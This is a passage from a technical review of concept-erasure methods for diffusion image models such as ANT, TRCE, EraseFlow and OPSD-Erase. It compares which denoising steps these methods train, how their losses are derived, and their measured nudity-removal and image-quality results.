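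Two other groups have rerun ANT on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their results conflict. In *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that ANT removed 99.9% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected in images from sexual I2P prompts, compared with 88.2% for ESD. Adversarial prompts succeeded 5.3% of the time against ANT and 73.7% against ESD. But ANT's FID was worse (25.4 against ESD's 15.4), and its images had large distorted areas.

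Bandara and colleagues found nearly the reverse. In their tests, ANT preserved the quality of ordinary images but erased less, with unsafe rates of 32% on P4D and between 61% and 70% on three versions of Ring-A-Bell. It still did better than ESD on most of their prompt sets.

Zhang and colleagues counted detections scoring above 0.2, while Bandara and colleagues counted only those above 0.6. The lower threshold should have led Zhang and colleagues to find more nudity, but they found less, so the detector doesn't explain the conflict. It is more likely that the two groups trained ANT to very different strengths.

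Bandara and colleagues report an unsafe rate of 68% on P4D for MACE, another erasure method, while Chen and colleagues report 8%. On I2P, Bandara and colleagues' MACE model did slightly worse than the unedited one. Their setup may not have suited every trained method, and it could have hurt ANT's results too.

ANT did much worse on other kinds of content. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it removed the target in only 44% of images for objects and 14.5% for artistic styles, compared with 69% and 100% for ESD. Brushwork forms in the late steps, so a method that corrects those steps should do well on styles. ANT's poor result on styles suggests that something other than timing limited the erasure, perhaps the choice of weights or the training settings.

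### Late steps in TRACE and chosen steps in SDErasure

*TRACE* (Carter, 2025) also changes only late steps. It compares this with fine-tuning on all steps but never states where the late steps begin, so other researchers cannot repeat the comparison or use it to choose a cut-off. It also reports that I2P has 400 prompts, when it has 4,703. *TRACE* therefore adds little evidence for late correction.

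Miao, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SDErasure* that no single window of denoising steps suits every concept, and that each concept depends on a few critical steps. They find these steps with a diffusion classifier, which adds noise to a picture and has the model predict that noise under different prompts. The prompt with the smallest prediction error fits the picture best. Repeating this at different noise levels shows where the concept most affects the prediction.

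SDErasure then trains the model at those steps, either to match the prediction for a replacement concept or without a replacement. Miao and colleagues report that SDErasure improves FID from 9.51 to 6.74. It chooses steps for each concept, but it also adds a loss that preserves the early steps, so its treatment of the start of sampling is closer to ANT's than to TRCE's.

### Whether the kind of concept explains the difference

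Bandara and colleagues measured when 36 concepts are active, 12 each of harmful content, objects and styles. They compared pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a nude woman", and recorded how much the extra word changed the output of the cross-attention layers at each of 30 steps. Half of the total change had occurred by about step 4 for harmful content, step 6 for objects and step 9 for styles. The order was the same on SDXL, a larger model.

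Some researchers' choices fit this pattern. Chen and colleagues, who target harmful content, train on early denoising steps. In Key Step Concept Unlearning (KSCU), Zhang and colleagues start at step 25 of 50 for styles and step 15 for everything else.

Differences between concept categories cannot explain the main disagreement, since TRCE and ANT both target nudity. These differences are also fairly small. Even for styles, half of the prompt's effect comes in the first third of sampling. KSCU skips that third and still removed the chosen style from every test image, so the steps where a concept is most active need not be the only ones where training can remove it.

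There is good evidence that the early steps matter for nudity. Bandara and colleagues suppressed the concept in the cross-attention layers during sampling, in one window of steps at a time. On P4D, suppressing it in the first five of 30 steps lowered the unsafe rate from 70% to 38%. Suppressing it in the last ten lowered the rate only to 67%, while suppressing it throughout lowered it to 19%. Late suppression also reduced the CLIP score about three times as much per step. These figures come from an intervention during sampling, and changing the weights may have different effects.

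Zhang and colleagues report similar evidence, although they argue for later correction. They gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "naked woman" for only the first five of 50 steps and let it finish without a prompt. The image could still be explicitly nude, so those five steps had already determined enough of the figure for the model to complete it unprompted.

### What counts as early

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. The table converts the training windows to a 50-step run. It includes *GRACE* (2026), which avoids the noisiest states because they carry little meaning and the last ones because they leave little room for change.

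| Method | Steps trained | Description in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| TRCE | 0–25 | Early |
| GRACE | 10–30 | Intermediate noise |
| KSCU, most concepts | 15 onwards | Later stages |
| KSCU, styles | 25 onwards | Later stages |

Steps 15 to 25 fall within TRCE's "early" window, GRACE's "intermediate" window and KSCU's "later" window for nudity. All three methods could be getting much of their effect from these ten steps.

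The word "early" means even less for few-step models. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) mostly uses SDXL-Turbo, which can make a picture in one step, so that the first step is also the last. The paper reports that training on a small number of early steps was enough to remove a concept even from pictures made in 30 steps, and supports this with a set of sample images.

Early correction also has a practical weakness, because a user can start the model from a partly denoised image. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* tests this by having the original model run the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the erased model run the rest. A model fine-tuned with TRCE would miss up to ten of its 25 corrected steps, though the cross-attention edit would still affect the remaining steps.

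### What the ablations and metrics show

The most direct comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained ESD against nudity on different parts of the trajectory:

| Steps used in training | Reduction in detected nudity | Adversarial success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.2% | 73.7% | 15.4 |
| First 70% | 90.4% | 57.7% | 69.7 |
| Last 70% | 85.9% | 80.9% | 15.2 |

Training on the early denoising steps erased more but ruined the images. Zhang and colleagues argue that these steps build the coarse, low-frequency structure of an image before the fine, high-frequency details that define a concept are available, so training can reduce the loss only by distorting that structure. They conclude that erasure should not alter the early steps.

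The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The run on all steps also trained the early ones, and its FID was normal. The collapse occurred only when training omitted the last 30% of steps, so early correction cannot be the whole cause. The two partial windows also share the middle 40% of the steps. The frequency argument is hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that five prompted steps can be enough to produce a nude.

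TRCE is another counterexample, since its erasure loss covers only the first half of sampling and its image quality remains good. The most likely reason is the term that keeps the unprompted predictions steady at every step, which ESD lacks. When Chen and colleagues removed this term, the unsafe rate on I2P fell to 0.2%, but FID worsened from 12.1 to 14.6. TRCE also trains with a learning rate one tenth of KSCU's.

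Training only on later denoising steps doesn't by itself improve erasure. Restricting ESD to the last 70% of steps cut training time by 19% and left FID almost unchanged, but made erasure slightly weaker on both nudity tests. KSCU does much better, removing 96.5% of detected nudity with an FID of 14.1, but it also varies the wording of the erase prompt and corrects the unprompted prediction. Those additions must account for much of the gain. Optimised adversarial prompts still succeeded against KSCU 47% of the time.

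The quality scores cannot show which paper's choice of denoising steps is better. Chen and colleagues calculate FID against the original model's pictures, while Zhang and colleagues use real photographs, so the scores of 12.1 for TRCE and 14.1 for KSCU are not comparable. Neither FID nor the CLIP score measures whether an edited picture keeps the layout that the original model would have produced from the same noise, and preserving that layout is ANT's main aim.

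For nudity, the evidence favours including early steps, with a separate loss to protect ordinary images, but it doesn't support training on early steps alone. No published test varies the range of corrected steps in TRCE or ANT while holding the rest of the method fixed. Such a test would show how much the timing contributes.

Zhang and colleagues point out that if training treats the steps separately and corrects a late step before an early one, the early correction can send the model to different late states, where the late correction no longer helps. KSCU therefore works through its window in order, using states from the student's own rollouts. TRCE's stored states come from the original model and stay fixed during training, so some of its corrections may apply to states that the edited model no longer reaches. OPSD-Erase avoids choosing a window by correcting every step of the student's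 rollout.

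## Learning from whole trajectories of a safe prompt in EraseFlow

ESD, TRCE and ANT correct the model's predictions one state at a time. EraseFlow, which Kusumba and colleagues released in November 2025, scores a whole sampling trajectory. It takes trajectories that lead to harmless pictures and trains the model to make them likely when the prompt asks for nudity. The method comes from the theory of generative flow networks, which Kusumba and colleagues also use to argue that the erasure can be exact.

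### Generative flow networks and trajectory balance

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object in a series of random steps. Training aims to make the probability of producing each finished object proportional to its score, called the reward. Researchers have used GFlowNets to design molecules piece by piece, with a higher reward for molecules that should bind more strongly to a protein. Ordinary reinforcement learning would tend to settle on the best-scoring molecule, while a GFlowNet should produce a variety of good ones.

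*Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) compares the process to water running through pipes. Water enters at the starting state, divides at each junction and drains out at the finished objects. The amount that reaches an object is its reward, and the total is $Z$. If there are two possible objects with rewards 3 and 1, $Z$ is 4 and the network should produce them with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4.

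For this to work, every route from the start $s_0$ to a finished object $s_n = x$ must satisfy the trajectory-balance condition:

$$Z\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_F(s_i\mid s_{i-1}) = R(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_B(s_{i-1}\mid s_i)$$

$P_F$ is the probability of taking a step. $P_B$ is the share of the water in a state that came from a particular earlier state. The condition includes $P_B$ because several routes can lead to the same object. Suppose two routes lead to the object with reward 3 and carry equal amounts of water. The right-hand side is 1.5 for each, so each route must have probability 1.5/4, or 3/8, for a total of 3/4 as required. The training loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, and the network learns $Z$ along with the step probabilities.

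In a diffusion model, the route is the sampling trajectory $x_N,\dots,x_0$. $P_F$ becomes the denoising step $p_S(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ and $P_B$ becomes the fixed noising step $q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})$. The sampler has to add fresh noise at each step, so that $p_S$ is a bell curve around the network's predicted next state.

GFlowNets also have an older condition, detailed balance, which covers a single step:

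$$F(x_t)\,p_S(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = F(x_{t-1})\,q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})$$

Here $F$ is the flow through a state, and the network must estimate this flow at every noise level. According to *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021), losses of this kind take many updates to carry information about the final reward back to the early steps. Trajectory balance avoids this delay because one loss covers all the steps.

### The constant-reward loss

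Kusumba and colleagues first used a reward model, which measured how much better the finished picture matched the safe target prompt than the erase prompt. Many concepts have no reliable classifier, though, and training can exploit a classifier's mistakes. EraseFlow therefore gives the same reward $\beta$ to every trajectory sampled under the safe prompt and zero to all others. For a safe trajectory $x^*$, the loss is

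$$L = r^2,\qquad r = \log Z - \log\beta + \sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_S(x^*_{t-1}\mid x^*_t,c)}{q(x^*_t\mid x^*_{t-1})}$$

The trajectory comes from the safe prompt, but $p_S$ receives the erase prompt $c$. Since $q$ is fixed, the gradient with respect to the student's weights $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = 2r\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p_S(x^*_{t-1}\mid x^*_t,c)$$

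Training makes the safe steps more probable under the erase prompt when $r$ is negative and less probable when $r$ is positive. For example, if $\log Z$ is 0, $\log\beta$ is 2.5 and the sum is −4, then $r$ is −6.5, and training raises the sum until it reaches 2.5. The loss excludes trajectories with zero reward because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

For nudity, the erase prompt is "nudity" and the safe prompt is "fully dressed". In each training iteration, the model generates one complete 50-step trajectory under the safe prompt. The trainer then pairs the trajectory's states with the erase prompt, computes the loss on 10 random steps from the first 40 and on all of the last 10, and updates a LoRA and $\log Z$. Training takes 20 iterations, or about three minutes.

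Half of those steps come from the last fifth of sampling. Kusumba and colleagues report weaker erasure when they trained only on early steps or on steps chosen uniformly at random. This is surprising, given the evidence that the early steps largely determine whether a picture shows a nude. The result may be partly because the logarithm of a bell curve divides each step's squared error by that step's variance. The variance shrinks towards the end of sampling, so late errors count for more in the sum.

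### Results on nudity

Kusumba and colleagues tested EraseFlow on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a NudeNet cut-off of 0.6. The table gives unsafe rates:

| Model | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93.66% | 59.49% | 55.2% | 100% |
| ESD | 13.3% | 13.92% | 11.0% | 78.81% |
| Detailed balance, reward model | 8.3% | 6.39% | 14.1% | – |
| Trajectory balance, reward model | 2.1% | 2.53% | 1.7% | – |
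| EraseFlow | 2.8% | 0% | 0.6% | 33.89% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 16.94% |
| EraseFlow with AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.42% |

The I2P column covers only 142 prompts, and the unedited model produces nudity for nearly all of them, so EraseFlow's 2.8% (four images) is not comparable with TRCE's 1.3% on 931 prompts.

EraseFlow does much worse on UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that uses the model's weights to search for prompts. Kusumba and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate from 33.89% to 1.42% by combining EraseFlow's image network with the text encoder from AdvUnlearn, a method that trains on adversarial prompts. The combination made pictures match their prompts less well, so they fine-tuned the text encoder for another ten epochs. FID was still higher, at 22.2 compared with 17.9 for EraseFlow alone.

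The size of that reduction is uncertain. Most of the rates in the last column, including 33.89%, correspond to a whole number of images out of 118, although the paper lists 142 prompts. No whole number out of 118 gives 1.42%, so the combined model may have been tested on a different set of prompts.

Detailed balance left more nudity than trajectory balance on all three prompt sets. Kusumba and colleagues report in their conference slides that training with detailed balance became unstable and eventually collapsed, which they attribute to poor credit assignment across the denoising steps. Replacing the reward model with a constant made little difference to erasure. The difference on I2P, 2.1% versus 2.8%, is a single image, and EraseFlow did slightly better on the other two sets. The constant reward is useful mainly because it removes the need for a classifier.

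EraseFlow also has trouble removing many similar concepts. After Kusumba and colleagues erased a single celebrity, the person remained recognisable 1.4% of the time. This rose to 28% with five celebrities and 65.6% with 100.

### Proposition 1

Kusumba and colleagues support the method with a theorem, Proposition 1. It has two main assumptions: that the edited model reaches zero loss, and that the original model satisfies trajectory balance under the safe prompt. The conclusion is that at every step

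$$p_S(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = p_T(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c_{\text{safe}})$$

where $T$ stands for the original model. The erase prompt would then produce exactly the same distribution of images as the safe prompt did before the edit.

The proof writes out the balance condition for both models, with the same reward $\beta$, and subtracts one from the other. The reward and the noising terms cancel, which leaves

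$$\log Z_S - \log Z_T + \sum_{t=1}^{N}\big[\log p_S(x^*_{t-1}\mid x^*_t,c) - \log p_T(x^*_{t-1}\mid x^*_t,c_{\text{safe}})\big] = 0$$

Kusumba and colleagues then conclude that every term in the sum must be zero. This doesn't follow for a limited number of trajectories, because a difference of +0.5 at one step can cancel −0.5 at another, but it does follow if the equation holds for all possible trajectories. The probabilities of all trajectories from the same starting noise add up to one in both models, so the two values of $Z$ must be equal, and each trajectory must have the same probability in both models. Whitammer and colleagues' own theorem likewise requires zero loss on every complete trajectory, whereas EraseFlow trains on 20.

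The assumption about the original model is harder to defend. A GFlowNet in balance produces images in proportion to their reward, so with a constant reward it would produce all images equally often, which no useful image model does.

Suppose the original model makes only two pictures under the safe prompt, each in one step: a person in a coat 75% of the time and a person in a suit 25% of the time. Balance with a constant reward would require both $0.75Z = \beta$ and $0.25Z = \beta$, which is impossible. A student that reached zero loss on both pictures would draw them equally often, so it would not match the safe prompt's distribution. The proposition is correct only under an assumption that real models don't meet.

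The reward would have to reflect how often the original model makes each picture. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026), a later GFlowNet method, avoids this by balancing the edited model's steps against the original model's, so that the edited model learns only how to deviate from the original.

Proposition 1 also covers only the exact erase prompt. Even if "nudity" came to produce nothing but clothed people, "a nude on a beach" might still produce a nude. Kusumba and colleagues' test of different safe prompts suggests that this matters:

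| Safe prompt used in training | Unsafe rate on I2P |
|---|---|
| Fully dressed | 2.8% |
| A person in complete clothing | 7.0% |
| Empty prompt | 9.8% |
| A person in a long-sleeve business suit | 29.6% |
| A red car | 38.0% |
| A bowl of fruit | 51.4% |

If the proposition's conclusion held in practice, a bowl of fruit would work as well as any other safe replacement, since "nudity" would produce only fruit. The unsafe rate of 51.4% means either that training left the distributions far from equal or that the change didn't carry over from "nudity" to the wording of the I2P prompts, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, EraseFlow's low unsafe rate depends heavily on a well-chosen safe prompt, and the theory doesn't explain how to find one.

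### Why training does not reach zero loss

The clearest evidence on this comes from *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which examined EraseFlow's training on FLUX. Kusumba and colleagues set $\log\beta$ to 25 for this model. Over 100 training steps, $\log Z$ moved only from −0.195 to −0.182, so $r$ stayed negative and every update pushed towards making the safe steps more probable.

Grebe and colleagues then lowered $\log\beta$ by 0.5 at each step, so it fell below $\log Z$ around step 51. The images degenerated at about step 60. EraseFlow apparently works on FLUX only while it is far from the balance that Proposition 1 requires.

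In a true GFlowNet, the size of $\beta$ would not matter, because doubling every reward doubles $Z$ and leaves the probabilities unchanged. EraseFlow uses the same small learning rate for $Z$ as for the rest of the model, so $Z$ changes too slowly to adjust. Whitammer and colleagues found a higher rate for $Z$ helpful. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Kusumba and colleagues found poor erasure and unstable training when $\log\beta$ was 1 or less, the best results between 2 and 3, and weaker erasure again at 50 and above. This sensitivity suggests that training doesn't reach balance on the older model either, although Grebe and colleagues did not examine it.

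If $r$ is always negative, a simpler loss should do the same job. Grebe and colleagues dropped $Z$, $\beta$ and the square, which leaves only the log probability of the safe steps. For FLUX, each of those terms is a squared difference between velocities, plus a constant:

$$-\log p_S(x^*_{t-1}\mid x^*_t,c) = \frac{\Delta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\big\|\hat v_S(x^*_t,t,c) - v^*_t\big\|^2 + \text{const}$$

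Here $\Delta_t$ is the step size, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the step, and $v^*_t$ is the velocity that carried the safe trajectory from $x^*_t$ to $x^*_{t-1}$. This is close to Concept Ablation, which also trains the model's prediction for the erase prompt to match the prediction for the safe prompt at states from safe pictures.

The simpler loss performed about as well. Its unsafe rate was 8.5% on I2P and 44.9% on Ring-A-Bell, compared with 9.8% and 42.5% for the full EraseFlow loss. These differences are small relative to the variation between repeated EraseFlow runs. At least on FLUX, the GFlowNet theory adds little to ordinary matching along a safe trajectory.

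Because the push never fades, the developer has to decide when to stop. When Grebe and colleagues used EraseFlow to erase the cartoon character Stitch from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the character was still recognisable in about 77% of images after 14 epochs and in none after 15. By then, three other cartoon characters were recognisable in only about 30% of their images. Erasing Angela Merkel from FLUX reduced the average recognition rate for three other politicians to 17%. The loss has no term for retention prompts, so nothing in it directly counters this damage.

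### Safe trajectories and erase prompts

EraseFlow trains the student on states sampled with the safe prompt, but a user who wants nudity samples with an erase prompt. Both rollouts start from the same kind of random noise. If the student's steps under the erase prompt exactly matched those under the safe prompt, it would only visit states that the safe prompt reaches. Any error, however, can take it to states that training never covered.

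In the toy model with a clothed figure at −1 and a nude at +1, the safe trajectories all end at −1. If an early error leaves the student at 0.3, outside the range of those trajectories, training may not have changed its response to the word "nudity" there, and it could continue to +1. Zheng and colleagues make the same objection to most existing editors. EraseFlow uses fresh rollouts of the model it is editing, but this doesn't help if the erase prompt leads to points those rollouts don't reach.

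EraseFlow's erasure on FLUX is incomplete. When Grebe and colleagues used plain requests such as "a photo of a naked person", NudeNet still flagged 42 of 100 images, down from 77 for the unedited model.

There is less evidence that the choice of states is the cause. In the ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version of trajectory balance with a reward model erased nudity about as well as EraseFlow, even though it sampled its trajectories under the erase prompt. The comparison is rough because the two versions also differ in their reward.

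Grebe and colleagues' method, GEM, also trains on trajectories from the erase prompt, but it adds a push away from the teacher's prediction for that prompt. NudeNet flagged only 10 of GEM's 100 images for the plain requests. In a separate test with shorter trajectories, NudeNet flagged 71 images without the push and none with it at full strength, while FID rose from 3.5 to 16.0. Most of GEM's advantage over EraseFlow therefore seems to come from the push, and changing only the training states may achieve little.

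## Teacher corrections on the student's own trajectory in OPSD-Erase

OPSD-Erase, by Zheng and colleagues, trains the student on every state of its own rollouts, using a frozen copy of the original model to provide the target at each state. OPSD stands for on-policy self-distillation, an idea from language models. *D-OPSD* (2026), which applies the idea to fast image generators, describes it as one model acting as both student and teacher under different contexts. In OPSD-Erase, the contexts are two prompts, such as "a nude woman in a garden" for the student and "a clothed woman in a garden" for the teacher.

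Each part of OPSD-Erase appeared in earlier work. ESD takes its states from the student, and Concept Ablation uses a safe target prompt. *FlowErase-OPD* corrects whole student rollouts with the same squared loss, but its teachers are trained with reinforcement learning. OPSD-Erase doesn't need to train a teacher because it uses the original model with a different prompt.

### Errors at states outside the training data

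Zheng and colleagues call this problem training–inference inconsistency. A developer edits the model on one set of states, but the edited model then visits others. Imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert, has the same problem. A learner that trains only on the expert's states makes a small mistake, reaches a state the expert never visited and makes a bigger mistake there. One remedy, Dataset Aggregation, is to let the learner act and then ask the expert what to do in the states the learner reached.

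A two-step example shows how this can defeat an erasure. Suppose the latent is a single number, with clothed figures at −1 and nudes at +1, and sampling starts at 0. Under the safe prompt, the teacher moves from 0 to −0.5 and then to −1. Off-policy training uses the states 0 and −0.5 from that rollout to teach the student to make the same two moves when the prompt is "nudity". The student learns the second move perfectly but misses the first by 0.1, so its own rollout lands on −0.4, a state that training never covered. If the student still responds to "nudity" there as the original model would, it goes to +1, producing a nude.

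| Where the trainer checks | State | Student moves to | Teacher moves to | Half the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy, step 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.005 |
| Off-policy, step 2 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| On-policy, step 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.005 |
| On-policy, step 2 | −0.4 | +1 | −1 | 2 |

The off-policy loss is only 0.005, even though the model draws a nude. The on-policy loss is 2.005, nearly all of it from the state where the erasure fails. Training on that state teaches the student to go from −0.4 to −1, so the picture is clothed even if the small first error remains.

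The example is exaggerated, since a network that has learned the right move at −0.5 will usually do something similar at −0.4. How quickly the learned behaviour fades with distance has to be measured. The example also assumes that the teacher's corrections are good at −0.4. Early in training, the student's rollouts still lead to nudes, so the teacher has to continue a half-drawn nude under a prompt for a clothed person. The teacher saw few such mismatches in its training on captioned pictures, and its corrections there may be less reliable.

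### From a divergence to a squared difference

The aim is that at each state the student visits, its next step under the erase prompt $c$ should match the teacher's next step under the safe target prompt $c_{\text{safe}}$. The derivation starts with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, so that the next state follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution):

$$p_S = \mathcal N(\mu_S,\bar\sigma^2 I),\qquad p_T = \mathcal N(\mu_T,\bar\sigma^2 I)$$

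Here $\mu_S$ is the student's update from the state $x_t$ under $c$, and $\mu_T$ is the teacher's update from the same state under $c_{\text{safe}}$. The sampler sets the variance $\bar\sigma^2$, so it is the same for both.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of $\log(p_S/p_T)$ over next states $x$ that the student would produce. With equal variances the normalising constants cancel, leaving

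$$\log\frac{p_S(x)}{p_T(x)} = \frac{\|x-\mu_T\|^2-\|x-\mu_S\|^2}{2\bar\sigma^2}$$

A next state from the student has the form $x=\mu_S+\bar\sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard random noise. Substituting this gives

$$\log\frac{p_S(x)}{p_T(x)} = \frac{\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2+2\bar\sigma\,\epsilon\cdot(\mu_S-\mu_T)}{2\bar\sigma^2}$$

The noise averages to zero, so the second term disappears:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)=\frac{\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2}{2\bar\sigma^2}$$

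Summing these terms along each student rollout and averaging over rollouts gives the divergence between whole trajectories. The order of the two distributions matters because the average is taken over trajectories from the first. Here the first is the student's, so the method needs student rollouts. Kumari and colleagues put the original model's safe trajectories first when they derived Concept Ablation, so their average is over safe pictures. Their variant that trains on noised pictures of the unwanted concept approximates the opposite order. OPSD-Erase extends that idea by using the student's actual rollouts.

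The derivation follows Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionOPD*, who wanted to combine several specialised teachers, such as one for legible text and one for attractive pictures, in a single student. Their formula has a problem with deterministic samplers. If the two updates are 0.2 apart, the divergence is 2 at $\bar\sigma=0.1$ and 200 at $\bar\sigma=0.01$, and it becomes infinite when the noise disappears. Li and colleagues therefore drop the variance and keep the squared difference, and Zheng and colleagues do the same:

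$$L_{\text{erase}}=\mathbb E_{\text{student rollouts under }c}\left[\sum_t \tfrac12\big\|\mu_S(x_t,c)-\mu_T(x_t,c_{\text{safe}})\big\|^2\right]$$

This is a substitute for the divergence, but in the *DiffusionOPD* experiments, deterministic rollouts were up to five times as efficient for training as rollouts with a high level of added noise.

Changing the student's weights affects both its update at a given state and the states it will reach. The gradient accounts for only the first effect because training treats the stored states as fixed, which avoids computing gradients through the entire rollout. The updated student then generates the next rollout, so the new states reflect the changed weights.

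### Every step counts, but not equally

Both updates start from the same state, so their difference depends only on the two networks' predictions. For a diffusion model with the DDIM sampler it is

$$\mu_S-\mu_T=\Big(\sigma_s-\alpha_s\frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}\Big)(\hat\epsilon_S-\hat\epsilon_T)$$

and for a flow-matching model with Euler steps it is

$$\mu_S-\mu_T=(s-t)(\hat v_S-\hat v_T)$$

The loss is therefore the usual squared error between predictions, weighted differently at each step. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $\alpha_t$ is close to zero at the start of sampling, so the first factor is largest there. The same error in predicted noise adds more to the loss in the early steps, which probably helps with nudity, since those steps largely determine whether a nude appears.

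With flow matching, the weight of each step depends on its width, and many schedules do not space the steps evenly. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation in Diffusion Models*, Chow, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured steps near the end of sampling on Stable Diffusion 3.5 that were 5.75 times as wide as those near the start. The weight scales with the square of the width, so the same velocity error would count about 33 times as much near the end. If the Z-Image schedule in OPSD-Erase is similarly uneven, the loss there mostly concerns detail. Correcting the whole trajectory removes the need to choose a window of steps, but the sampler's schedule still affects how much each step counts.

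### The training procedure

Algorithm 1 in the OPSD-Erase paper begins with two copies of the original model. One stays frozen as the teacher. The other becomes the student and receives a LoRA in its attention layers. Each training iteration then goes as follows:

1. The trainer draws a batch that is half erase prompts, each with its safe target prompt, and half retention prompts.
2. The student generates a picture for each erase or retention prompt in 10 steps, starting from fresh noise. The trainer stores every state along the way.
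3. At each stored state, the student computes its update again under the same prompt. The teacher computes its own update from that state, using the safe target prompt if the student had an erase prompt and the same prompt if it had a retention prompt.
4. The trainer adds up half the squared differences over all steps and prompts, and adjusts the LoRA to reduce the total. The changed student then produces new rollouts.

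For a retention prompt $c_{\text{keep}}$, the loss has the same form as before but with one prompt on both sides:

$$L_{\text{keep}}=\mathbb E_{\text{student rollouts under }c_{\text{keep}}}\left[\sum_t \tfrac12\big\|\mu_S(x_t,c_{\text{keep}})-\mu_T(x_t,c_{\text{keep}})\big\|^2\right]$$

The student starts as a copy of the teacher, so this loss begins at zero and grows only if erasure disturbs ordinary pictures. The proportion of retention prompts in the batch sets the balance between forgetting and preserving.

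The prompts come from short templates. To replace cats with dogs, the trainer pairs "a small cat on a chair" with "a small dog on a chair", so that only the subject changes. The unwanted concept is always the main subject. Zheng and colleagues use 2,000 training prompts for sexual content and 2,360 for a wider set of harmful content.

The retention prompts are about unrelated subjects, such as a rabbit on the grass or a teapot on a table, so the loss does little to directly protect the harmless subjects closest to the target, such as swimmers or classical statues when the target is nudity. Lee and colleagues found that applying Concept Ablation repeatedly did the most damage to such closely related subjects.

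### Measuring errors along the trajectory

Zheng and colleagues test their explanation with a probe that runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They give the edited model and the original model the same starting noise and the same erase prompt, and record two quantities at each step:

$$d_t=\frac{1}{n}\big\|x_t^{\text{edited}}-x_t^{\text{original}}\big\|^2$$

$$e_t=\frac{1}{n}\big\|\mu_S(x_t^{\text{edited}},c)-\mu_T(x_t^{\text{edited}},c_{\text{safe}})\big\|^2$$

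where $n$ is the number of values in the latent. The first is the distance between the edited model's rollout and the original's. The second is the update error, the gap between what the student does at its current state and what the teacher would do there under the safe prompt. One graph adds up the update errors over the rollout, and another plots each error against the distance.

The probe compares OPSD-Erase with three other editing methods. Concept Ablation trains on fixed pictures. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the cross-attention matrices by direct calculation, much like the first stage of TRCE, and uses no sampling states. SPM, from *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), is a very small adapter designed so that a developer could attach it to many related models without retraining.

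All four methods have a lower total error than the unedited model, and OPSD-Erase has by far the lowest. Concept Ablation's error is fairly small near the original trajectory but rises sharply farther away. UCE and SPM show no such rise but have substantial errors throughout. Zheng and colleagues conclude that incomplete erasure is a failure to follow the safe update on the states the model visits, and that only on-policy training corrects this failure.

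That conclusion goes further than the probe can support. OPSD-Erase minimises $e_t$ during training, up to a constant factor, so a low value confirms that the training worked and carried over to new rollouts. A method trained on this measure is expected to beat methods trained on other measures.

SPM is at a particular disadvantage because its default target is different. Lyu and colleagues normally use an empty prompt as the replacement and push away from the concept, which gives the same target as ESD. In the earlier numerical example, that target was −0.1, while the prediction for a safe prompt was 0.4 and the unedited prediction was 0.5. An SPM that reached its target would be 0.5 away from the safe prediction, five times as far as the unedited model. In the probe, SPM did better than the unedited model, but unless Zheng and colleagues changed its default target, part of its error comes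 from being trained toward a different target.

Concept Ablation is a fairer comparison because it also aims for a safe prompt. Its error rises with the student's distance from the original model's rollout under the erase prompt. This resembles the failure in the two-step example, but the graph does not measure distance from Concept Ablation's training data, which consists of noised pictures of the safe concept. A student that successfully turns a nude into a clothed figure moves away from the original model's rollout and probably towards those pictures. Distance also tends to grow over a rollout because both models start from the same noise, so the larger errors at greater distances may partly be larger errors at later steps.

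ESD would have been informative to include because Gandikota and colleagues already trained it on states from the student. Its target would put it at a disadvantage, as SPM's does, but its errors could still show whether training on student states is enough to keep error from rising with distance.

### Training states differ from test states here too

OPSD-Erase does not fully remove the mismatch it sets out to fix. Its training states come from the student itself, but they are sampled with different settings from those used in tests. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, training rollouts take 10 steps at a guidance scale of 4, while tests use 50 steps at 7.5. On Z-Image, the guidance scale is 4 in both, but training uses 10 steps at 512 by 512 pixels, while tests use 40 steps at 1,024 by 1,024.

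The change in guidance could matter even at a single state. The rollout and the loss in Algorithm 1 use the same update, so the matched updates presumably include guidance. Let $\delta_\varnothing$ be the student's remaining error in the unprompted prediction and $\delta_c$ its error in the prompted one. After guidance at scale $s_g$, the error is

$$(1-s_g)\,\delta_\varnothing+s_g\,\delta_c$$

With $\delta_\varnothing=0.4$ and $\delta_c=0.3$, the two errors cancel at a guidance scale of 4, so the training loss is zero. At 7.5, they leave an error of −0.35. OPSD-Erase still erases nudity well at 7.5, so such errors must be small or mostly harmless in practice. But if the method works with five times as many steps and nearly twice the guidance, a moderate mismatch in states does not always prevent erasure. It is therefore less certain that mismatch explains why other methods fail.

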